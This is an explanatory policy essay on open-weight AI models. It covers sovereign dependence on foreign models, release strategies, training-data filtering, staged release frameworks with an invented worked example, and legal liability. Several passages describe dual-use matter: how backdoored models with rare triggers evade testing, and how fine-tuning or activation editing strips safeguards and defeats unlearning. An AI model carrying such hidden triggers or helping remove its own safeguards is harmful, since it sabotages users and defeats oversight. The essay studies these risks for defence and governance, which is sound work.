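National AI projects depended more on American models, at least until the end of 2025. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 adapted existing open-weight models. Some used more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Five companies supplied the models for 35 of these: Meta's Llama was used 14 times, Mistral's models seven, Google's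 Gemma six, Alibaba's Qwen five and OpenAI's Whisper three.

Two of the five, Meta and Alibaba, have become less dependable, though both still publish some models. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private after safety reviews. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. Greece, Chile and Saudi Arabia all built national models on Meta's Llama. Meta's caution may be entirely justified, but if it keeps its best work private, these countries will have to find another base or accept a weaker one.

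Mistral is the obvious European alternative. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says its models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more per token. Poland's Mistral-based national project was announced in February 2025, and Consensus Drift found no new national project that chose Mistral as its base in the rest of that year. Qwen became the base for one new national project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates.

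The supply of Chinese open models depends on Beijing as well as on the companies. In July, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options going as far as a ban on publication. After China proposed export controls in October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examined the consequences for AI sovereignty and said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the same proposal as a reminder that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it has not decided to do so.

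Beijing has reasons to let publication continue. The Jamestown Foundation describes open release as part of a national strategy that hedges against American restrictions on computing power. Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped each release. These reasons might no longer hold if someone used a Chinese model to carry out a serious attack, or if China gained a lead large enough to be worth guarding.

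The Centre for Future Generations rightly warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another", but the new dependency is milder. An American order can stop a closed service within hours, whereas a Chinese ban on publishing new models would leave users with a working model that slowly fell behind. A clinic that uses the model to transcribe conversations might not notice for years. A security team would notice sooner, although attackers who rely on downloaded models would be stuck with old ones too.

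Lawfare describes a subtler dependency, comparing China's open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms once supplied to Ethiopia. A supplier attracts customers with free weights, and they then come to rely on the surrounding technology. The comparison fits a government that buys the model, data centre and maintenance from one Chinese supplier, but it fits much less well when a customer runs only the weights and can choose among several hosts.

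More publishers in more countries would reduce all these risks. Just Security argues that American limits on open release would mainly push foreign users towards Chinese models. Hedlin (2026) wants safer open-weight models to become an American national priority (*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The question was still unsettled in December, when, according to Dille (2026), the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

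### What inspection can find

A model can also serve its maker's interests while it runs on someone else's machine. Buyers of foreign models worry about political bias, such as evasive answers about Taiwan or the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square. They also worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. A coding model might write secure code for most customers but insert a weakness when a request names a certain ministry.

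Forrester warns American companies about Chinese state access to their data. The concern is strongest when a company sends data to a service in China. Downloaded weights cannot send anything abroad by themselves, and an operator can run them on a machine disconnected from the internet, although the model could still give bad advice or write sabotaged code.

People who hold a model's weights can inspect and retrain it. They can also test the exact version they will use as often as they like, and its maker cannot quietly change it afterwards. Users of closed models lack these advantages. Holding the weights helps with political bias, because a tester can ask the same questions in several languages, compare the answers with those of other models and train the model on better ones. A slant in how the model summarises ordinary news would be harder to catch, because a summary can be slanted without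 being false.

Backdoors are even harder to detect, because testers see only the behaviour that their tests provoke. If the trigger appears in a share *p* of test requests, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a trigger in one request out of 10,000, a thousand tests would all miss it about 90% of the time, and roughly 30,000 tests would be needed to cut that chance to 5%. A saboteur could also choose a trigger phrase that ordinary requests never contain, in which case *p* is zero and no number of ordinary tests would reveal the backdoor.

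Some tools examine the model file directly. The Centre for Future Generations mentions Guardian, a commercial product that scans for backdoors in a model's structure and for attacks that start when the model runs. Such a scan may miss harmful behavior the model learned in training, because that behavior is spread across billions of ordinary-looking weights. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, but nobody can yet predict everything a model will do from its weights.

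Retraining works best on faults that somebody has already found. If the new examples never include the input that triggers a fault, the fault may remain. Retraining can also weaken a model's safety measures. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users did this by accident and standard tests did not detect it.

Auditors could look for planted material in the training data, but the developers of most leading open-weight models keep those data private. Until developers share them, a hospital that adopts a foreign model has to limit what an undiscovered flaw could do. For example, the hospital could let the model draft letters that a doctor reads before signing, but give it no access to the software that controls drug doses.

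## Choosing how, when and to whom to release a model

A developer with a finished model can keep the weights private, post them for everyone, or choose one of several options in between. Once the public has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. A developer that is unsure about the risks can therefore start with a more closed arrangement and open up later, though the people who have to wait miss the benefits of access in the meantime.

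### Six ways to release a model

The table starts with the arrangement that leaves the developer most control.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it gives up | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with monitoring | The power to watch use, close accounts and repair faults for everyone | Users' privacy from the provider and their protection against a cut-off | Yes |
| Looser service for vetted users | The same control, with fewer refusals for users such as security teams | Equal access, since many people cannot pass the vetting or never hear of it | Yes, apart from what users have already done with it |
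| Weights for approved parties | Private use, inspection and retraining by those parties | Monitoring, and access for everyone else | Only while every holder keeps the file secure |
| Delayed release of weights | The benefits of open weights later on, and time to prepare | Months of use by people outside the early group | Until the day of publication |
| Smaller open version | Cheap private use of a modest model, and control of the strongest one | The strongest model's abilities on users' own machines | No, but the public holds a weaker model |
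| Full release at once | Everything that users gain from having the weights | Control, and time to prepare | No |

Giving weights only to approved parties has a precedent in medical research. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares it with databases such as UK Biobank, which admit only trusted researchers and hold them to security standards. But a single leak turns this arrangement into a full release. If each of *n* holders independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% for 10 holders and 87% for 200. The arrangement therefore suits a handful of laboratories much better than every hospital that might want a copy.

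Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, but researchers don't yet know how easily an outsider could reconstruct the part on the server. A developer could also share an encrypted copy, but encryption that keeps the weights unreadable while the model runs is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far smaller than any leading model.

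Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners examined the model first, a wider group then got access through a service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

A developer can compromise by openly releasing a smaller, less capable version of a model. Google, for example, publishes its Gemma models and keeps the larger Gemini models closed. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to one part of a model, so that the developer could leave that part out of the public copy. The *Framework* notes that they have shown this only at small scale.

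### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off external filters, so the developer has to build lasting protection into the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. The developer can instead keep the model from learning it.

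O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology, using a two-stage filter. A simple program searched each training document for terms typical of texts on dangerous biology and cleared any document with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small AI classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

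The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models differed only in their training data. For the stricter version, the researchers removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For the milder version, they kept the caught documents that the classifier judged harmless in the final phase, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

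The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on fairly harmless biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the test hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities barely changed, though *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the stricter filter.

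The filtered models were also slow to learn the missing material. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, they still scored below the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on unrelated text, which an ordinary user might do for innocent reasons, quickly weakened those safeguards but did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

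EleutherAI describes this as resistance and does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so computing power is a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of assembling the data, noting that the biology test and similar tests, with their accompanying texts, cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense could deter an amateur working alone, but it would help much less if a well-funded group retrained the model and shared the result.

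Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood the hardest test.

Filtering training data can remove specialised knowledge from a model, but seems to do little about general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is harder to filter for than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that had never read about software flaws would be little use for repairing them. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. They also report that a filter OpenAI tried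 on gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter matter.

Newer experiments are encouraging but small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject during the main training. In a model with one billion weights, restoring what an unfiltered model knew took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The subject was ordinary medical knowledge, which few developers would want to suppress in a real model.

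Some developers of specialised biology models already filter training data by subject. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Filtering for general models is often less advanced. Reflection AI removed personal data and explicit content from Beam's training data, but left filtering for particular harms to future models.

### Training a model to resist alteration

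Developers can also train a finished model in ways meant to make its safeguards harder to remove. This would be easier to adopt than filtering because it doesn't require a new model, but the results so far are poor.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them specially trained to strengthen their safeguards, against nine kinds of alteration, with many settings for each. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. It counted only alterations that lowered a model's score on a general ability test by no more than a tenth, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. All 21 models, including the specially trained ones, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one alteration.

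According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such methods commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Inventors may be testing mainly against the alterations they had in mind. Release decisions should count only resistance that outsiders have measured, and for now it is safest to assume that refusals will disappear. Filtering offers some protection where the danger depends on rare knowledge.

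### Three proposed procedures

Özcan and colleagues want developers to match a model's openness to the safety they can demonstrate. Most models could stay fully open. A model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers. A model that nobody could release safely would stay closed. The developer would have to show that release is safe, preferably by a common standard. Government AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Until they do, the proposal gives developers general guidance but no specific threshold to test a model against.

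Zhang deals with an earlier step, deciding which attacker a test should represent. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. One of Zhang's two worked profiles is a lone researcher with graduate training in microbiology, several months and almost no money. The other is a group of five criminals with good technical skills, up to $1 million and about a week, but little knowledge of their target. The researcher would mainly want help with planning, so a test should use participants who already know biology. The criminals would want the model to fill gaps in their knowledge over several sessions. Zhang leaves it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable and to set any rules for staged release.

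The *Framework*, published in November 2026 by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, goes all the way to a decision. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and assigning responsibility. The developer sets thresholds by weighing four things together:

- where and how people will use the model
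- who might cause harm with it
- what it can do after a well-resourced party has altered it
- how well society can withstand the harm

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The *Framework* divides possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Published weights reach all four groups at once, so the *Framework* advises setting lower capability limits for open weights than for a monitored service. The evaluation then puts the model in one of three zones.

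| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added measures by the developer and hosts | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer a service while assessing the weights |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome | Suspend the release and reassess |

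The *Framework* takes its red lines from a companion document and gives no numerical limits. Developers still have a lot of room for judgement, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in procedures that let it publish. Another difficulty is that the *Framework* gives weight to society's resilience without specifying whose resilience should count. A published model reaches every country at once, including those whose hospitals are slowest to install updates.

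The three proposals fit together fairly well. A developer could use Zhang's profiles to design the tests and the *Framework* to reach a decision, while outside bodies gradually set the common limits that Özcan and colleagues want. They differ mainly on who decides. Under the *Framework* the developer largely judges its own model, whereas Özcan and colleagues think the central problem is that companies rely on their own judgement alone.

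### An invented model taken through the framework

Suppose a company has finished Heron, a general-purpose model that is especially good at programming. All the figures that follow are invented.

The company first identifies the risks. Its main worry is that criminals will use altered copies of Heron to break into corporate networks. It also lists accidents, such as customers weakening safeguards while retraining the model for harmless purposes, or a flaw in Heron spreading to hundreds of products. To keep the example short, we assume that tests in biology and other fields raise no concern.

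The company then sets thresholds before running any tests. It starts from OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces. A model can reach that level by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". The company turns this criterion into two tests on simulated networks. Heron will enter the yellow zone if it completes three or more attacks in 20 attempts on an undefended network, and the red zone if it completes even one in 60 attempts on a network with active defenders.

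The company chose 60 attempts because a small test could easily miss a real danger. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, but less than a 5% chance of failing 60 in a row.

The company assumes that the attacker is Zhang's group of five criminals. The group could download a copy of Heron that someone more skilled had altered, so the company has a professional team remove Heron's safeguards and try to make the model better at attacks. The same team also alters the best existing open model, so that the comparison is fair.

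| Model | Undefended network, successes in 20 attempts | Defended network, successes in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Heron as the company would publish it | 1 | 0 |
| Heron after alteration | 9 | 0 |
| Best existing open model after alteration | 6 | 0 |
| Best closed model | 19 | 14 |

The altered version counts, so the evaluation puts Heron in the yellow zone. The difference between nine successes and six could easily be due to chance, so Heron may add little to what attackers can already download. That makes a long delay harder to justify, but it doesn't move Heron into the green zone, because the company set its limit in absolute terms.

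To reduce the risk, the company chooses a staged release. Security teams and software maintainers get Heron first, through a service, and paying customers get it eight weeks later. The company announces in advance that, if no test reaches the red zone, it will publish the weights once maintainers have fixed 80% of the serious flaws that the early users confirm, or after 20 weeks at the latest. The 20-week limit prevents slow maintainers from delaying publication indefinitely while attackers use a comparable model.

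In week 10, the company improves Heron's ability to use other software. The *Framework* calls for new tests after a material change in training data or methods, the model's design, its use of tools or the way it is released. The altered version succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts on the undefended network and still never succeeds on the defended one. By week 12, early users have confirmed 400 serious flaws and maintainers have repaired 250, or 62.5%, so the company waits to publish the weights. It publishes them in week 17, when maintainers have repaired 325 flaws, or 81%.

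A single success on the defended network would have led the company to suspend the release, keep Heron as a monitored service and perhaps publish a smaller model after testing it separately.

In the last stage, the company assigns responsibility by naming a committee that can stop the release. It also gives outside auditors full access, publishes the results for the altered version, and tells hosts which uses it prohibits and where to report dangerous copies. If someone later makes Heron good enough to beat the defended network, the company can only warn people, ask hosts to remove copies and help defenders respond.

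Another company could reasonably choose a limit of two successes or five, or require 90% of repairs to be finished. The *Framework* would allow any of these. Its yellow zone also permits a staged release without specifying what must happen between stages, so a company could wait 17 weeks, change nothing and publish at the same level of risk. In this example, the repair target makes the delay useful.

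### How the same decision could go wrong

If the company had tested only the version it planned to publish, it would have seen one success in 20 attempts, put Heron in the green zone and released the weights at once. Hossain and colleagues warn that developers often evaluate only the original model.

The company could also have run the right tests but chosen its limits afterwards. After seeing nine successes, its managers might have persuaded themselves that ten had always been the sensible limit. Zhang compares fixing the attacker's profile beforehand to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial, which make it harder to report only convenient results. Thresholds also need to be set beforehand, and as numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that "meaningful uplift", a phrase often used for help with biological weapons, describes the right concern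 but is too vague to enforce consistently.

Even a precise threshold is of little use to outsiders if the developer keeps the assessment result private. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

It is also a mistake to release a model before defenders have had a chance to prepare, even if it tests well. If the company had released Heron the day it finished testing, maintainers would have had none of the 325 repairs that came from the early users' work. Companies that have already promised customers a launch date are especially likely to make this mistake, so they should agree on the early-access period before announcing a date.

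### If a rival publishes anyway

A developer may object that this care achieves little when a competitor can publish a similar model next week. The case of gpt-oss supports this objection to some extent. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

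The objection is strongest against permanently withholding a model that is barely better at attacks than those already in circulation. It is weaker when the model is well ahead of every open model, because releasing it would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

A delay can be worthwhile even if a rival cuts it short. Suppose that in week 10 a competitor publishes a model as capable as Heron. The company loses the remaining seven weeks of its head start, but the repairs maintainers have already made also protect against attackers who use the competitor's model. If the company shares its test results, defenders also get an early idea of what other models of similar ability can do once altered.

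As Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, developers can also ask what they would want the whole field to do. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for when open release is justified, starting with voluntary ones and moving towards law. Standards would weaken the objection only to the extent that serious competitors followed them, and the companies that cause concern may not follow a voluntary standard. But developers can publish their own limits and test methods without waiting for an agreement. This is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model, and it gives competitors and regulators something specific to adopt or criticise.

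## Deciding who answers for harm after release

A developer can test a model carefully and publish it in stages, and the model may still harm someone. Arguments about who is then accountable often go wrong because "accountable" has two meanings. It can mean that outsiders are able to examine the model and contradict the developer's claims, or that the developer has to put harm right or pay for it. Publishing weights improves the first kind of accountability and weakens the second, so supporters and critics who disagree about whether open models are more accountable may both be right.

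### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a model's weights can attack it as a real attacker would, examine its internal activity and repeat the developer's tests. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced of its time.

One finding about safety training depended on this kind of access. Developers had hoped that a method called unlearning would remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. A model treated this way does badly on questions about the subject, so a tester who can only send it questions may conclude that the knowledge is gone. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing their internal activity. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a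 model a dangerous subject, so the knowledge must still have been there. A company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning might let outsiders run the fine-tuning test, but editing a model's internal activity requires the weights.

A model's weights don't show where its knowledge came from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers train many open models partly on the outputs of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard form. A hospital using such a model therefore can't tell whether the model's refusals reflect its developer's choices or another company's.

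Some legal questions also depend on facts that no inspection of weights could establish. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit over books that Anthropic used in training. An American court held that training on the books was lawful, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. An outsider needs a developer's records to learn how it got its books. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face even declare their training datasets in the site's standard fields.

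Developers' own documents fill few of these gaps. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model, and about three quarters had fields on safety. But in the safety sections, developers often warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without saying how anyone had tested it. Popular models were no better documented than the rest.

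### One harm, five parties

Suppose that in 2027 a large company publishes a general-purpose model. A three-person firm retrains it to answer questions about medicines and uploads the result to a hosting site. The retraining unintentionally makes the model less likely to warn about dangerous doses. A European pharmacy chain downloads this version and builds it into an app for customers. A woman asks the app how much of a painkiller her father can take with his blood thinner. The app gives a wrong answer, and her father spends two weeks in hospital.

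| Party | Could it have foreseen the harm? | Could it have stopped it? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In general terms, since retraining often weakens safeguards | Before release, by testing and warning; hardly at all afterwards | Yes |
| Modifier (the small firm) | Yes, by testing the retrained model on dangerous doses | Yes, by fixing the model or not uploading it | Probably not |
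| Host | Only if someone had reported the model | It could delete its own copy, but not the pharmacy's | Probably |
| Deployer (the pharmacy chain) | Yes, since customers were bound to ask about doses | Yes, by testing the app or sending such questions to a pharmacist | Yes, and it could insure itself |
| User (the daughter) | Hardly, since the app came from a pharmacy | By asking a pharmacist | No |

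The pharmacy chain is the natural party to answer for this harm because it knew what the app was for, could have tested it and can afford to pay. The developer should share the responsibility if it knew of a specific weakness and didn't disclose it, and the small firm should share it for skipping an obvious test.

Deliberate misuse is much harder to deal with. If an anonymous person retrains the same model to write blackmail messages and a stranger uses it at home, the victim may never identify either of them. The developer and the host are easy to find, but they did not intend the harm and may not have known about it. One company usually trains and runs a closed model and keeps account records, so investigators at least know where to begin.

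Investigators can sometimes trace an altered model to the published one it came from, or find a hidden mark the developer placed in the weights. The *Framework* warns that people can defeat both methods with some effort. It also describes responsibility as unsettled when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### How far licence terms can be enforced

The developer in the example might have published its model under terms that forbade unsupervised medical advice. Such terms usually appear in an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model. Only 106 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied included such a policy in their model cards or licences.

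Usage policies are also hard to enforce. Ordinary open-source licences rest on copyright in code that people wrote, and courts may decide that model weights have no such protection because a computer produces them. A policy that isn't part of the licence needs the user's agreement, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The licence may also contradict the policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but publishes most of the models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that grants broad rights without conditions on use. A developer that can't see how people use its model will seldom know when someone breaks the terms.

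Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as models are reused. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, the code-sharing site. When a model had an AI-specific licence, which typically restricts use, the application kept that type of licence only 4.2% of the time. Among applications using StarCoder, a programming model, 321 declared a licence, and 314 of those had dropped StarCoder's terms. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application removed restrictive clauses.

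These studies compared licence labels. Dropping a label doesn't cancel the original terms, so a developer might still win in court, but people using the application have no warning that the terms exist. Licences can influence a pharmacy chain with a legal department, which has reason to look up the original terms, but they are close to useless against a blackmailer.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, argues that a ban in the terms of use can count against the developer by showing that it foresaw the crime. Developers may also be liable for versions that others have modified, the study argues, and hosting a model outside Germany does not guarantee protection. It advises developers to prefer models that they host themselves. If courts adopted this reading, the threat of prosecution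 could discourage open release of image models even if no legislature had voted to restrict it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. As a rough guide, the Act covers models that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

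| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documents to businesses that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Required | Required |
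| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, modify and share it. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, and must not make money from the model. This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the data.

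The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, a category for models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold. Özcan and colleagues point out that, because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users.

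A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original amount of computing is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

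Almost no fine-tuning comes near this limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 300 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. If the original model took 10^25, the modifier would have to use more than 18,000 times as much computing to become a provider. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. The limit sensibly exempts the small firm in the example, but it also exempts anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, since that takes very little computing.

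A foreign developer can also pass its duties on to a business that uses its model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a developer clearly excludes use in the EU, a business that still builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. The pharmacy chain could then have to document for regulators a training process it knows nothing about.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models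 already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers owe these duties to regulators, and any fines go to the authorities, so none of this pays the father's hospital bill.

### Claims for compensation in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets injured people seek compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect or the causal link, provided they show that it is likely.

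The father would therefore have a good claim against the pharmacy chain. The chain could not avoid liability with a disclaimer in the app, since the directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to the victim. It also could not reduce its liability by blaming the small firm.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the small firm were three volunteers who shared the model as a hobby, they would not be liable under the directive, and the pharmacy chain would be liable for the defect in their model as well as for its own mistakes. That seems fair, because the chain chose to use the volunteers' unpaid work with patients.

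It is less clear how the exception applies to large developers. Under the directive's preamble, software counts as commercial if people pay for it or, in most cases, provide personal data in exchange. Posting it on an open repository doesn't by itself make it commercial. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its cloud service falls somewhere between these cases. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, so a court might decide that releasing weights alone doesn't qualify for the exception.

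It is also unclear who is liable for modified models. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, takes on a maker's liability. But the directive counts a modification as within the maker's control if the maker "authorises or consents to" it. A victim could argue that an open licence does this by giving everybody permission to modify the model. The developer could reply that it had no say over what the small firm did. The preamble offers the developer some support, since merely making it possible to connect another company's component doesn't count as consent. An open licence goes further, though. Until courts settle the point, a commercial developer shouldn't assume that its responsibility ends when someone else retrains its model.

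Hosts face less risk of liability. An online platform is liable for a product it merely lists only if it lets consumers buy from traders, leads the average consumer to believe that the product comes from the platform or a trader it controls, and fails to identify a responsible business in the EU within a month of a victim's request. A site where engineers download free files will rarely meet all these conditions.

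Many of the harms critics of open models fear are also outside the directive, which covers only death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A company can't use it to claim compensation for a ransomware attack, and a person can't claim for an invasion of privacy or a financial loss alone. A blackmail victim who had lost only money would have to rely on other national laws. A victim with an injury the directive does cover, such as diagnosed psychological harm, would still have to show that the model was defective, but a model that writes a persuasive letter on request may be working as its maker intended.

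### The rules in the United States

In August 2026 the White House showed technology companies a voluntary framework for examining the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to unnamed people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption covers models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Without a published text, developers can't be sure which models are exempt.

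California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Because the threshold is based on computing, publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the law. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law gives an injured member of the public a new right to sue the developer. The laws would not cover the small firm or the pharmacy chain, since neither trained a model of that size.

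American officials also struggle to find out where open models are used. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are already common across the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track. A victim who doesn't know which model a product contains can't tell whether the model's developer ignored a known fault. Businesses could solve part of this problem cheaply by recording which model and version each product uses and who modified it, and a court could order them to produce that record.

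### Whether open models should be exempt

The case for an exemption is strong when the developer is a university or a group of volunteers. Paperwork that a large company can hand to its lawyers might stop such developers from publishing, and the public would lose a model that anyone could have studied. Some duties also make little sense for open models. A developer can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines, so a law requiring this would effectively ban open release.

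Supporters add that restrictions on open models miss much of the danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. This is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services too, but a weaker reason to exempt open models, because a company that runs such a service can screen the training examples, close an account or shut the service down.

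The case against an exemption rests on the same lack of control, because testing a model before release matters more if nobody can correct it afterwards. For the most capable models, the reported American exemption does the opposite. It would ask a developer that keeps its weights and monitors its users to submit a model for review, but would not ask this of a developer that publishes an equally capable model. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones in August, which may have made the exemption look harmless. But by November a downloadable Chinese model matched Mythos 5 at hacking, and an American company could publish one just as capable.

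An exemption can also reward openwashing. It lets a company that releases weights but hides its training data skip documents that would have told regulators and customers much more than the release does. The EU partly addresses this by still requiring exempt companies to summarize their training content.

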